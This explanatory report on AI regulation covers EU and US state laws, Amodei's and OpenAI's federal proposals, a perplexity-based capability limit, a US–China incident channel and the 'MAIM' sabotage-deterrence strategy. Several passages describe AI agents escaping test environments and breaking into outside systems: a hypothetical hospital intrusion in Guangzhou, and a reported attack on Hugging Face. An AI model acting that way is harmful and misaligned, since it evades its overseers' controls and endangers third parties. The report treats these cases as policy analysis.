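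### The binding rules so far

The European Union and several American states have gone further. Their laws mostly cover developers based on training compute, which is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of a model's arithmetic.

| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Applies from | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Anyone who puts such a model on the EU market, with extra duties above about 10²⁵ FLOP | Above that level: test the model, reduce severe risks, secure it and report serious incidents | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
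| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with the main duties for those with revenue over $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new model, report serious incidents within 15 days | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Broadly the same large developers | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |

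For a company with $40 billion in annual revenue, the largest EU fine would be $1.2 billion. With a 25% chance of detection, the expected fine would be $300 million, more than the $200 million gain in the example. California would have to prove 200 violations to take away the same gain. The state laws must therefore work mainly through publicity and the threat of lawsuits.

SB 53 also doesn't impose the same requirement on every developer. It penalises a company for breaking its own safety framework, so a company that writes a stricter one has more ways to break the law. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53, which Mowshowitz takes as a sign that developers will give the state one document and use another "for real". California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

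SB 315 in Illinois adds audits. If the audits are thorough, they could matter more than a somewhat larger fine, because without them a disclosure law relies on companies to describe their own failures accurately.

Regulators have had little time to enforce these laws. The European Commission gained the power to fine model developers only on 2 August 2026, and New York's law hasn't yet taken effect. In California, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI disputed this reading. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over the incidents described earlier, but a lawsuit comes after the harm and can take years.

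The EU's AI Act binds the companies it covers whether or not they agree to it, while an accord binds only those that sign. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the voluntary code of practice that the Commission offers as a way to comply with the Act, but it still has to obey the Act. A company that declined to sign the White House accord would have no obligations under it.

### Amodei's plan for Congress

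Anthropic used to campaign mostly for disclosure, and supported all three state measures. It changed its position in June 2026, when Amodei described political institutions as very slow in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that he came to see disclosure as insufficient because Claude Mythos Preview had disrupted cybersecurity around the world. He proposed that an agency be able to block unsafe models, much as aviation regulators can ground aircraft.

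The framework Anthropic published with that essay would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and tell the agency about serious incidents within 15 days.

On 30 November, in the essay that announced Anthropic's delay, Amodei set out five principles for a federal law. UA.News gives the fullest account of them:

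1. Developers assess the risks before they train a model or use it internally, as well as before they sell it, and report serious incidents publicly.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models for biological and cyber threats, loss of control and other dangers to national security. The regulator can forbid a release.
3. Every developer accepts embedded evaluators.
4. A developer waits about 60 to 90 days before it uses a significantly more powerful model to improve later ones. The regulator can extend the wait, with narrow exceptions for safety work.
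5. Developers may not train or deploy models beyond set levels of capability until their safeguards are good enough, and the regulator sets the levels. A limit on the compute used to raise capability is the alternative, but Amodei prefers the first approach.

The rules on internal use would fill an important gap. A law that applies only when a company sells a model does not cover an unreleased model that helps to build its successor or breaks out of a test environment.

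Anthropic's 14-day wait is at most a quarter of what Amodei wants the law to require. This fits the argument for legislation, which is that a company can accept a longer delay if its rivals have to accept it too. In the earlier example of a 120-day development cycle, the legal wait would lengthen the cycle by up to 50–75%, compared with 12% for Anthropic's wait.

A developer could try to avoid the wait by splitting one large advance into a series of models, none "significantly" more powerful than the one before. The regulator could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that completed the wait.

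Mowshowitz supports the principles but doubts that risk reports and tests would do much to constrain developers. He doesn't see how a law could define a good risk report well enough to stop a reluctant company from gaming it. His objection is weaker where the regulator does the testing and can refuse a release, because the company then has to satisfy the regulator. But the regulator would need staff who understood the models at least as well as the developer's staff did, and developers can pay such people far more.

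Others think the plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei considers a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would still oppose a pause that included everyone. If he would, the risk of China building powerful AI first is not his deciding reason for opposing a halt.

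### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control if it were far enough ahead of people, so better alignment alone wouldn't remove the need for a limit on superintelligence. Altman added that the limit could also rise as human capabilities grew. Before passing each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. At the first threshold, it would mainly have to show that people could still monitor what the model was doing, as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) explains.

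OpenAI wants shared standards so that a careful company doesn't lose out to a careless one. It complains that it has to make big safety decisions without knowing what its rivals do, and says its September pause came at a "real competitive cost". Amodei wants Congress to solve the same problem. UA.News points out that OpenAI doesn't explain what role the government would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, and Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea". Without a penalty, a developer would still gain by breaking the rules while others followed them.

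### Can perplexity measure the limit?

OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, which it calls its closest approximation to a model's IQ. In the earlier example, a model gave every correct word a probability of one quarter and so had a perplexity of 4. If the probabilities vary, the calculation uses their geometric mean, or typical value. For 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and its cube root is 1/4, so the perplexity is again 4. Researchers usually report its logarithm:

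log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*,

where *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities of the *n* correct tokens. A lower value is better.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI's figure fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 in later models. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% to at least 45%. Over the period of this seemingly modest gain, the models went from struggling with school mathematics to solving open research problems.

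In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that new abilities come mainly from better prediction, so developers should agree not to pass certain perplexity values until they can monitor models better. A shared measure would also work no matter how much of the research AI had automated. He concedes four flaws, which Mint's *Explained* quotes.

Developers' scores aren't directly comparable, because their test texts and training data differ and they split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with log probabilities that add up to −80. A developer that splits the passage into 100 tokens reports an average loss of 0.8 per token, while one that splits it into 80 reports 1.0. That difference is about as large as OpenAI's reported progress since GPT-3.5. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix the token problem, but developers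 would still need a common test text that none of them had trained on.

Perplexity also doesn't correspond to any task people care about. A regulator worried about cyberattacks would learn more from testing whether the model can carry one out.

Pachocki's most serious concession is his third, that perplexity misses gains from later training and from reasoning at length before answering. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in reasoning up to late 2025.

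In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on a broad index of capability rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35–75%). If the same were true of closed models, the limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts it would slow progress that much, because developers unable to lower perplexity would put more effort into other improvements.

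Finally, some text is inherently unpredictable, so nobody knows the lowest possible perplexity score. As models approach it, smaller improvements will represent larger jumps in ability, so enforcing a limit would require the most precise measurement when mistakes mattered most. Pachocki hasn't proposed an initial limit or a date. Perplexity could still be one warning sign among several, but a law that relied on it alone would be easy to get around.

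### Who would write the rules?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets rules that serve its own interests instead of the public's. In 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing it by spreading fear. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, makes a similar objection to the new essay. He argues that only established developers can afford the lawyers, so they would write the rules and shut newcomers out. He also asks who would restrain officials with the power to switch models off.

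According to UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok replies that capture usually happens slowly and behind closed doors, whereas the public is watching the argument over AI and distrusts the industry. But at least some of the drafting has happened out of public view. In October somebody leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, and one of the company's senior lobbyists then publicly promised revisions.

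Anthropic's proposals are partial evidence against Sacks's view. They exempt start-ups through revenue and spending thresholds, which a company trying to shut start-ups out would be unlikely to propose. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they follow the new rules, and wants states to be free to pass stricter ones. Companies that seek protective regulation usually want the opposite. The rules could still help Anthropic against large rivals, because it already has embedded evaluators and risk reports and they have less in place.

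Congress can reduce the danger without trusting Anthropic's motives. It could let the regulator choose the evaluators, publish the reasons for blocking each model, and give developers a quick appeal to a court. These measures would also partly answer Le Pogam's question about the officials.

### Would a law lose ground to China?

Trump has argued for lighter rules because China could catch up. This objection is serious because an American law can't bind a Chinese developer's work inside China.

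Amodei estimates that the American lead over China is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Suppose it is six months, and developers in both countries need 120 days for each generation of models. If a law added 90 days to the American cycle alone, the lead would shrink by 90 days per generation and disappear after two generations, or about 14 months. If the law added 60 days instead, the lead would last about 18 months. These figures are pessimistic because American developers could do other work during the wait, and Chinese developers would have weaker American models to learn from.

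Amodei would slow China by other means. He would block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment, cut off China's remote access to data centres, protect model parameters from theft and act against distillation. Evidence from DeepSeek suggests that chip controls slow Chinese developers for a few years. His plan depends on these controls as well as on domestic safety rules, so an administration that sells China better chips and rejects safety rules gives up both parts of it.

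Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, rejects the premise that removing rules makes a country safer. A law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, he disputes three assumptions behind it:

- **The lead will last.** He cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.
- **Rules slow innovation.** He replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty for investors, and that environmental standards helped create electric car makers such as Tesla and BYD.
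- **Being faster makes a country safer.** He argues that weaker oversight makes cyberattacks and disinformation easier now, biological weapons easier later, and uncontrollable AI more likely in the long run.

His strongest point is that a country gives up lasting protection for a lead that may disappear within months. His evidence on innovation is weaker, since much of it comes from research on environmental rules. A car maker that meets an emissions standard can still release its new model on time, but a 90-day wait is meant to delay developers. The rapid spread of AI also limits what domestic safety rules can do, because a foreign open-weight model can introduce the danger they were meant to prevent. Rules on securing models against theft don't have this problem, and they protect both the public and the American lead.

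### The fight over state law

A federal law can override state laws on the same subject, which is called pre-emption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a pre-emption measure, a ten-year ban on most state regulation of AI, as part of Trump's tax bill. According to Abiri, supporters warned that the United States would lose the AI arms race to China without the ban. OpenAI had made a similar argument in its submission to the White House that March.

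A bipartisan group of state attorneys general opposed the ban. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reports that Amodei called it "far too blunt an instrument" because states would lose the power to act while the federal government had no policy of its own. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December, citing a race with adversaries, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though such an order can't repeal a state law by itself.

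Competition with China is a better argument for replacing fifty sets of state rules with one than for replacing them with none. Complying with conflicting state laws takes companies time, and a single federal standard would fix that. Banning state laws without setting a federal standard would also remove requirements that barely slow companies down, such as reporting a serious incident within 15 days. Opponents of deregulation can also cite the rivalry. Rob Wiblin warns in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that China may already be stealing the parameters of American models, and suggests that Congress require companies to fix their security before they train more powerful ones.

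By late 2026 the dispute over pre-emption was mostly about what states would get in return. Mowshowitz says newer proposals at least offer some federal rules in exchange, and he would accept pre-emption limited to what the federal law already covers. Amodei wants a federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling". Anthropic's lobbyist promised to revise parts of the leaked bill, including whether federal rules would override state law.

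Federal legislation has largely stalled, but Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Wiblin, who favours strong rules, says they will have at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. They would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and eleven Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives to override a veto. Wiblin cites polling in which four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want safety rules even if development slows. Even so, Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's plan had a "chilly reception outside Anthropic".

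Wiblin expects narrower measures, such as security against theft, stronger export controls, protection for whistleblowers and mandatory incident reports, to do better. Congress could also attach rules to bills the president can't easily veto, such as government funding bills. Supporters of pre-emption can use the same method, as they did with the tax bill. A Democratic Congress is unlikely to pass pre-emption alone, and Trump is unlikely to sign strong safety rules alone, so a broad federal law would probably have to include some of each.

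## The US–China dialogue and incident channel

Slowing Chinese developers as well as American ones would take an agreement between the two governments. In September 2026 they agreed only to keep talking about AI's risks and benefits and to set up an incident channel, a line for one government to warn the other of a serious AI incident. Neither promised to limit what its developers build.

### What they agreed in September

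The first talks took place the weekend before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led them as part of a round of trade negotiations, and Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry counts this as the first dialogue. (The Biden administration had held a separate round in Geneva in May 2024, without announcing any agreement.)

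Both governments published the summit's results as the visit ended. The table draws on the White House fact sheet, as quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), and on the Chinese versions in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
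| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
| Terminology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Keeps "AI" |

If "superintelligence" has its usual meaning, a promise to report "SI incidents" would cover nothing that has happened so far, including the break-in at Hugging Face. Neither government seems to read the promise so narrowly, but a binding agreement would need to define the term, and the two governments don't yet use the same one.

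They haven't defined "incident" either. Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear what each side would tell the other. An investor quoted by The Straits Times asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and who would staff each end of the line.

### Did the November exchange take place?

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He had also suggested that later talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to The Express Tribune's *China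 says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its chip controls again. According to the Chinese account, both sides pledged to cooperate more on AI. The United States had not yet published its own account when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared.

The meeting seems to have settled little about AI apart from the understanding on human control of military decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two sides agreed "in principle to explore" a way of notifying each other, though its scope and operation are still unclear. That commitment is weaker than September's agreement to establish one.

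Officials had apparently planned a separate meeting for the dialogue. United Daily News, a Taiwanese outlet, reported that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November. When a reporter asked on 8 October whether senior officials would attend, China's foreign ministry referred the question to the department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn. By early December there was no public report that the meeting had taken place, been postponed or been cancelled.

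The preparations went through the trade negotiations, as in September. This helps because the trade teams already meet often. But a quarrel over tariffs or chips could also stop the AI talks, and finance officials don't normally handle computer emergencies. Trump and Xi have another chance to settle the details in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### How a warning would reach the other side

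Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to make their main developers report serious incidents. They would then need a shared threshold and probably some dedicated technical staff. A complete system would work roughly like this:

1. A developer discovers that its agent has entered a system abroad, and stops it.
2. It reports the event to its own government.
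3. Officials check the event against the agreed threshold.
4. If the event is serious enough, technical staff notify the other country. They give the times and network addresses involved and say whether the agent is still running.
5. The other side compares this with its own records and asks questions. The answers should help the victim without revealing how the model works or what the intelligence services know.

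The channel's usefulness depends on the threshold for using it. Triolo expects unauthorised access to websites or other online systems to be one trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Stan reports that, before the summit, the United States proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. The table applies each of these criteria to an agent that gets into a foreign hospital's network.

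| Threshold | The agent only reads files | The agent shuts the hospital down |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | Notify | Notify |
| Serious physical or economic harm | Don't notify | Notify |
| Threat to national security | Probably don't notify | Unclear |

A low threshold produces more notices, many of them about harmless events. But handling small incidents gives officials practice, and a notice that an agent has read files could arrive before the same agent does damage elsewhere.

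### An agent in a hospital across the border

Suppose an American developer is testing how well its agents can hack. At 2 a.m. on Monday, one agent leaves the test environment and gets into a Guangzhou hospital's network. While it searches for passwords, a server crashes. The hospital disconnects its computers and sends ambulances elsewhere, but nobody is hurt.

China would probably learn of the intrusion quickly, because rules that took effect in November 2025 give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a significant cyber incident. By morning, officials in Beijing might know that the traffic came from rented computers in the United States, but they wouldn't know whether criminals, a spy agency or a stray AI agent had sent it.

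The developer might know even less. OpenAI took nine days to work out that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. If the developer in this example took as long, Washington would have nothing to report for more than a week.

Once the developer found out, no federal law would clearly require it to tell Washington. California's SB 53 requires reports only to the state's emergency services office, and it covers a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. The developer might therefore have no duty to tell anyone. If it volunteered the information, American officials would have no agreed threshold and no published procedure for notifying China. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither side has publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

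Bessent's version of the channel lets each side warn the other about incidents involving its own models. In this case it would help more if the victim could ask without waiting for a warning. Beijing could send the addresses it had seen, and Washington could have, say, 24 hours to check them with cloud companies and developers. Nothing published so far requires either side to answer such a request.

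The hospital needs to know how the agent got in so that it can close the gap, but American hospitals may run the same software. Explaining the flaw to Beijing before those hospitals had fixed it would give Chinese hackers a way in. The two governments could agree to immediately send instructions for blocking the agent and to send the details of the flaw after a fixed delay.

### Why a denial may not be believed

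A hotline call saying that an attack was an accident would be hard to trust, because a government that had ordered the attack would say the same. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, called a hotline "a step in the right direction" but said it was unclear how either government would assure the other that an intrusion was not deliberate, The Straits Times reports.

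A hypothetical example shows how much the content of the notice matters. Suppose Chinese officials initially put the chance of a deliberate attack at 20%, and think Washington would send a notice after 90% of accidents and a false one after 60% of attacks. Receiving a notice would then lower their estimate only to 14%.

The notice might list every machine the agent entered and explain how to remove it. A spy agency would give up its access like that perhaps 5% of the time, so such a notice lowers the chance that the intrusion was an attack to about 1%.

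Silence is also evidence for the officials. With the first set of numbers, hearing nothing raises their estimate of the chance of an attack from 20% to 50%. Once governments expect prompt warnings, a developer that is slow to notice what its own agent is doing can make its government look guilty. A notification rule therefore needs a monitoring rule as well, or the channel could make some accidents more dangerous.

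### What made the Cold War agreements usable

Commentators have compared the channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, which was really a teleprinter. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct link in June 1963.

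On the Washington–Moscow hotline, each side wrote in its own language, so neither had to rely on hurried interpretation of speech. Each supplied the coding tapes for its own messages, which kept the messages private without exposing either country's more sensitive ciphers. Operators tested the line every hour. In June 1967, after Israel attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that carrier planes were on their way to investigate. Without that message, Soviet commanders could have mistaken the flight for an American intervention in the war.

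The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea set rules for what ships and aircraft could do, whereas the hotline only carried messages. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing each other at close range, and Soviet ships collided with the American destroyer *Walker* on two successive days in May 1967. Under the agreement, crews had to signal their manoeuvres and could not simulate attacks by aiming weapons at the other side's ships. Naval officers met every year to review what had gone wrong. They could work together because neither navy wanted to lose a ship by accident, and because the agreement didn't limit how many ships either country built.

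Johnson could explain the flight because he commanded the planes. In an AI incident, the developer has the logs and may not have read them, so the government answering the hotline may know no more than the one calling. It may also be harder to tell who is responsible, because an intrusion can pass through rented computers in several countries, whereas two naval crews could see each other's flags.

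Open-weight models make this even harder, because anyone can run one as an agent without the developer knowing. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, while the leading American developers mostly keep theirs closed. If developers had to report incidents, they would therefore report more American cases than Chinese ones, even if both governments enforced the rule honestly. To narrow that gap, cloud providers would have to report too.

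Another limit, shown by the two countries' military channels, is that a channel is least useful if a government treats refusing to talk as a form of protest. In August 2022, China cancelled the two navies' maritime safety talks in protest at the US House Speaker's visit to Taiwan. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

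Those naval talks have since resumed. Officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, reviewed the year's compliance with the rules for encounters between ships and aircraft, and chose topics for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that a broader memorandum on preventing military accidents has moved slowly, partly because American officials disagree among themselves. Agreeing on what counts as an AI accident is likely to take longer than it did for accidents at sea, which armed forces have had decades to learn to recognize.

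### Neither government has offered to slow down

In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation that would control or stifle AI, but conceded that the technology had some dangers, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already written that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reports.

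Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). On that view, any limit that let China catch up would make Americans less safe, even if it also gave safety researchers more time.

Xi asked the two countries to coordinate against AI's risks and keep the technology under human control, but he didn't propose developing it more slowly. China's main proposals are about who makes the rules. The foreign ministry wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance. When the United States and nine other countries signed a declaration on AI in November, the ministry objected to closed, exclusive groups, Yicai reported. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative asserts every country's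 equal right to develop AI. A State Council policy from August 2025 aims for more than 70% use of AI agents and devices by 2027, which is hard to reconcile with any wish to slow down.

Each side's position suits its place in the race. Beijing has reason to refuse a limit that freezes both countries where they are, because it would preserve the American lead, and Washington would not accept one that let China catch up first. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that cooperation is harder because China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A shared limit is possible only if both governments fear an accident more than coming second, and nothing either has said in public suggests that they do.

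The incident channel avoids this dispute because it doesn't affect either side's rank. It also needs no global institution, which Washington would reject, and no bloc that excludes China.

### Building trust or providing cover

Supporters see the talks as practice for broader cooperation. McGuire thinks they could help both governments understand the risks and build confidence. Melanie Sisson of Brookings doesn't expect a breakthrough but thinks a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. This is plausible because the receiving government can check each notice against its own records, so honest reports could gradually make the sender more credible. Officials would also learn whom to call and what the other side means by its terms.

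But this trust is narrow, because a government can report every stray agent truthfully while its developers train new models as fast as they can. Incident reports don't show whether the other side is holding back, so they can't provide the assurance that cooperation in a stag hunt requires.

A sceptic would add that the talks let both leaders look responsible while they compete harder. The events of a single week in November support this view. The United States restricted China's access to chips, China threatened countermeasures, both leaders praised their cooperation, and Bessent insisted on keeping the US lead. Voters who worry about AI may accept a dialogue as proof that somebody is dealing with the problem.

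The Cold War record doesn't settle the dispute. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a partial ban on nuclear tests less than two months after the hotline agreement. Washington and Moscow signed their first limits on strategic weapons the day after the naval agreement. However, negotiations on the test ban and the weapons limits had begun years earlier, so trust from the new channels can't explain them. The Soviet nuclear stockpile also grew roughly tenfold between 1963 and the mid-1980s, while the hotline was working.

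The criticism that the talks serve as cover is strongest if they replace a limit that the two governments would otherwise have accepted, but there is little sign of that. The Straits Times reports that Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", and both governments were resisting limits before the dialogue began. An incident channel would be useful even if it never led to limits, because an AI agent in a hospital network could cause a crisis between the two states while both continued to compete. The governments have announced a channel but have not yet said who would answer it.

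## Deterrence by sabotage and a verified limit on training

An incident channel does not limit what either government can build, but two proposals that American researchers published in 2025 would. In one, each state threatens to sabotage any AI project that could give a rival lasting dominance. In the other, the United States and China ban large training runs and let inspectors check compliance.

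### The threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls deterrence by sabotage Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither nuclear superpower will attack because the other could destroy it in return. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt chaired the commission that warned in 2021 of losing to China. Alexandr Wang headed Scale AI, Thunderforge's contractor, when the paper was published.

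The argument for deterrence by sabotage starts with what a state could do if it alone had superintelligence. It might invent weapons faster than anyone could respond, and perhaps disable its rivals' nuclear forces. No rival could rely on a promise not to do this, so a rival that saw such a project nearing completion would want to stop it. It could begin with spying and secret tampering, move on to open cyberattacks on a data centre or its power supply, and finally use missiles. If every state expects this response, none has much to gain by trying for dominance.

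An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that Washington and Beijing would each rush out a system they knew to be unsafe, because each fears the other's victory more than a disaster. MAIM is meant to prevent this, since a credible threat of sabotage would make either side's victory much less likely. Hendrycks and colleagues also think states would break a voluntary moratorium if nobody could detect cheating.

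MAIM works only if four conditions hold:

1. States can see how close a rival's project is to dominance.
2. Both sides recognise the red line, the point at which sabotage would begin.
3. Sabotage does enough damage to make the attempt pointless.
4. The victim doesn't respond by starting a war.

### Seeing the project and recognising the line

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than MAIM assumes. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warn in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), a commentary from the research organisation RAND, that poor intelligence might lead a state to attack too early.

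Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that these dangers come from any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That is true, but MAIM requires governments to prepare to act on what their spies report, which makes mistakes more dangerous. A false rumour led OpenAI to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, and a government that believed a similar rumour about a rival's superintelligence might attack a data centre.

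Even a small error rate could cause frequent false alarms. Suppose a government watches ten foreign projects and has a 5% chance each year of mistaking each one for an imminent bid for dominance. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is then about 40%. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps considers this long period of uncertainty the main danger and suggests that a faster, more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage answers in the same volume that speed leads developers to cut corners.

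MAIM's main red line is what Hendrycks and Khoja call intelligence recursion, or fully autonomous AI research and development. Wildeford disputes the plan's logic in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. He and Oscar Delaney doubt that either country could get far enough ahead to dominate, since they are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that recursion could turn a small lead into a decisive one. David Abecassis, another critic, objects that recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections it would take months to years.

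Recent experience at Anthropic suggests that the line would be hard to detect however fast AI advances. Even with access inside the company, METR could only estimate within a wide range how much development had sped up, and Anthropic's announcement that it had met its own threshold for automated research was based on a forecast. Full autonomy is a higher threshold and might be easier to recognise, but a foreign spy agency would know far less than METR did.

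Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a red line needn't be precise. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would provoke a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down the grid. But a grid failure is obvious, whereas a developer can automate its research a little more each month, so neither the developer nor its rivals may know when it has crossed the line.

### Would sabotage deter anyone?

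Rehman and colleagues point out that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a project costs 5 and superintelligence would be worth 100 to the state that built it. If sabotage only stops the project, the state should still expect to gain by trying unless sabotage succeeds more than 95% of the time. If sabotage also destroys data centres worth 50, a success rate above 63% is enough to deter the state. Quiet tampering with a training run therefore deters only if it almost always works, and the attacks that deter at lower success rates are also the most likely to start a war.

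Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can help even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. The threat would force that rival to spend money protecting its data centres, and repeated small attacks would warn it that worse was coming. This defence is reasonable, but it supports a weaker claim than the original one, because a state that is delayed and warned may still finish first.

Sabotage may also become harder. In 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja described security at most AI laboratories as "remarkably lax". Anthropic has since tightened its security, mainly to prevent theft, but the same measures keep saboteurs out. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

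MAIM's supporters therefore want states to avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals think they are preparing to seek dominance. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend nearly the reverse, which is to make the whole AI industry more resilient so that attacking it would achieve little. Their approach suits a world in which neither side's AI can overpower the other side. If one side's AI could, the other side should fear a well-protected project.

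### Could a victim hold back?

Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, because the attacker's aim is to disable a project before it succeeds. They also say the attacker needn't be identifiable. That answers the objection that MAIM lacks the certain retaliation of nuclear deterrence, but it doesn't settle what the victim would do next. A victim that couldn't tell who had attacked might blame the wrong country.

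MAIM gives states more reason to act early than nuclear deterrence does. A nuclear state can retaliate after a surprise attack, for example from submarines, so it has little reason to strike first. Waiting is dangerous for a state relying on MAIM because it has to sabotage its rival's AI project before the project is finished.

Hendrycks and Khoja prefer to compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Those efforts included air strikes in June 2025 and, reportedly, the Stuxnet computer worm, which destroyed uranium centrifuges in 2010. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, whereas a missile fired at a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would hit a nuclear-armed state. The Iranian case is therefore evidence that powerful states will sabotage a weaker one, but not that the United States and China could safely sabotage each other.

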